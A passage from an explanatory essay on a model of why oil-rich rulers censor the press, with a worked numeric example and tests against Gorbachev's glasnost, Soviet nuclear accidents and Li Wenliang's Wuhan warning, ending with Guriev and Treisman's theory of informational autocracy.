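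A simplified version shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the ruler receives *T* in revenue that depends on how well officials work and *R* from natural resources such as oil, which flows in however badly they work. Freer media would raise *T* by a proportion *g* but add a probability *q* that a revolt removes him and he loses everything. He gains from allowing them if

(1 − q) × [T × (1 + g) + R] > T + R

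In an invented example, *T* is 100, *g* is 10% and *q* is 5%. With *R* at 50, freer media are worth 152 to the ruler and censorship is worth 150, so he tolerates criticism. With *R* at 150, the figures are 247 and 250, so he censors. He switches to censorship once *R* passes 90. Oil makes his position more valuable without making good officials more valuable, so it raises what he could lose from a free press but not what he could gain.

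Egorov and colleagues tested this prediction by following countries over time. They found that media tended to be less free where oil wealth was greater, and the link was stronger in non-democracies.

The model assumes that one ruler decides how free the media will be and can judge the risk of revolt. It also assumes that he wants to know how his officials perform, that free media report this accurately, and that he can't easily learn it elsewhere. The secret police could inform him without informing the public, but they cost money and may make deals with the officials they watch.

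Gorbachev's early policy fits well. He wanted the press to expose bad officials, and he was becoming more tolerant when the price of oil roughly halved in 1986. Jiang's two letters also fit. His SARS letter gave the leaders useful information about their subordinates, while his letter about Tiananmen contained nothing they didn't know and gave citizens a reason to question the Party.

### Where the model fits badly

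Gorbachev's later years fit the model much less well. A ruler in the model knows the odds and accepts them, but Gorbachev badly underestimated how far open criticism would go. The ruler in the basic model also picks whatever level of freedom suits him, whereas by 1991 Gorbachev could not easily have restored censorship, because elected deputies, independent newspapers and national movements would have resisted it.

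The nuclear accidents fit the model badly for a different reason. In the model, the ruler lacks information that his subordinates have. But Soviet leaders knew about Kyshtym, and by May 1986 they had Volkov's explanation of Chernobyl. The villagers and the reactor operators lacked information. A ruler who cared only about supervising his officials would have had no reason to tell them, even when the operators' ignorance could destroy a reactor.

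In Wuhan, the local officials whom the central government needed to monitor also decided who could speak. The police who reprimanded Li worked for the local government, which had the most to lose from news of an outbreak. Leaders in Beijing might have judged his warning worth the risk, but nobody asked them before he signed the reprimand. A ruler who lets local officials censor will tend to lose the information that, according to the model, he should value most.

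It is also hard to tell how important a warning is until later. On 3 January 2020, Li's message could have been about a few cases that would not lead to an outbreak. A government that tolerates only criticism it already considers useful will punish many early warnings, since most look like rumours at first.

China's media are among the most tightly controlled in the world, although the model might predict a fairly free press because China imports most of its oil. This doesn't refute the statistical result, which is a tendency across many countries. China's leaders may get part of the benefit of a free press, with less of the risk, from substitutes such as the automated monitors. They also let newspapers criticise local officials more readily than national ones.

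A later theory explains Li's case better. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) describes rulers who stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent. Citizens judge this by their living standards, state propaganda and what a well-informed elite tells them through independent media. The ruler can improve the propaganda, censor the media, win over the elite or pay for more police. Li was one of the well-informed, and the police first silenced him. When his death made the government look cruel and incompetent, the government blamed local police and honoured him as one of its own. This repaired its reputation but did not make it safer for other doctors to speak.
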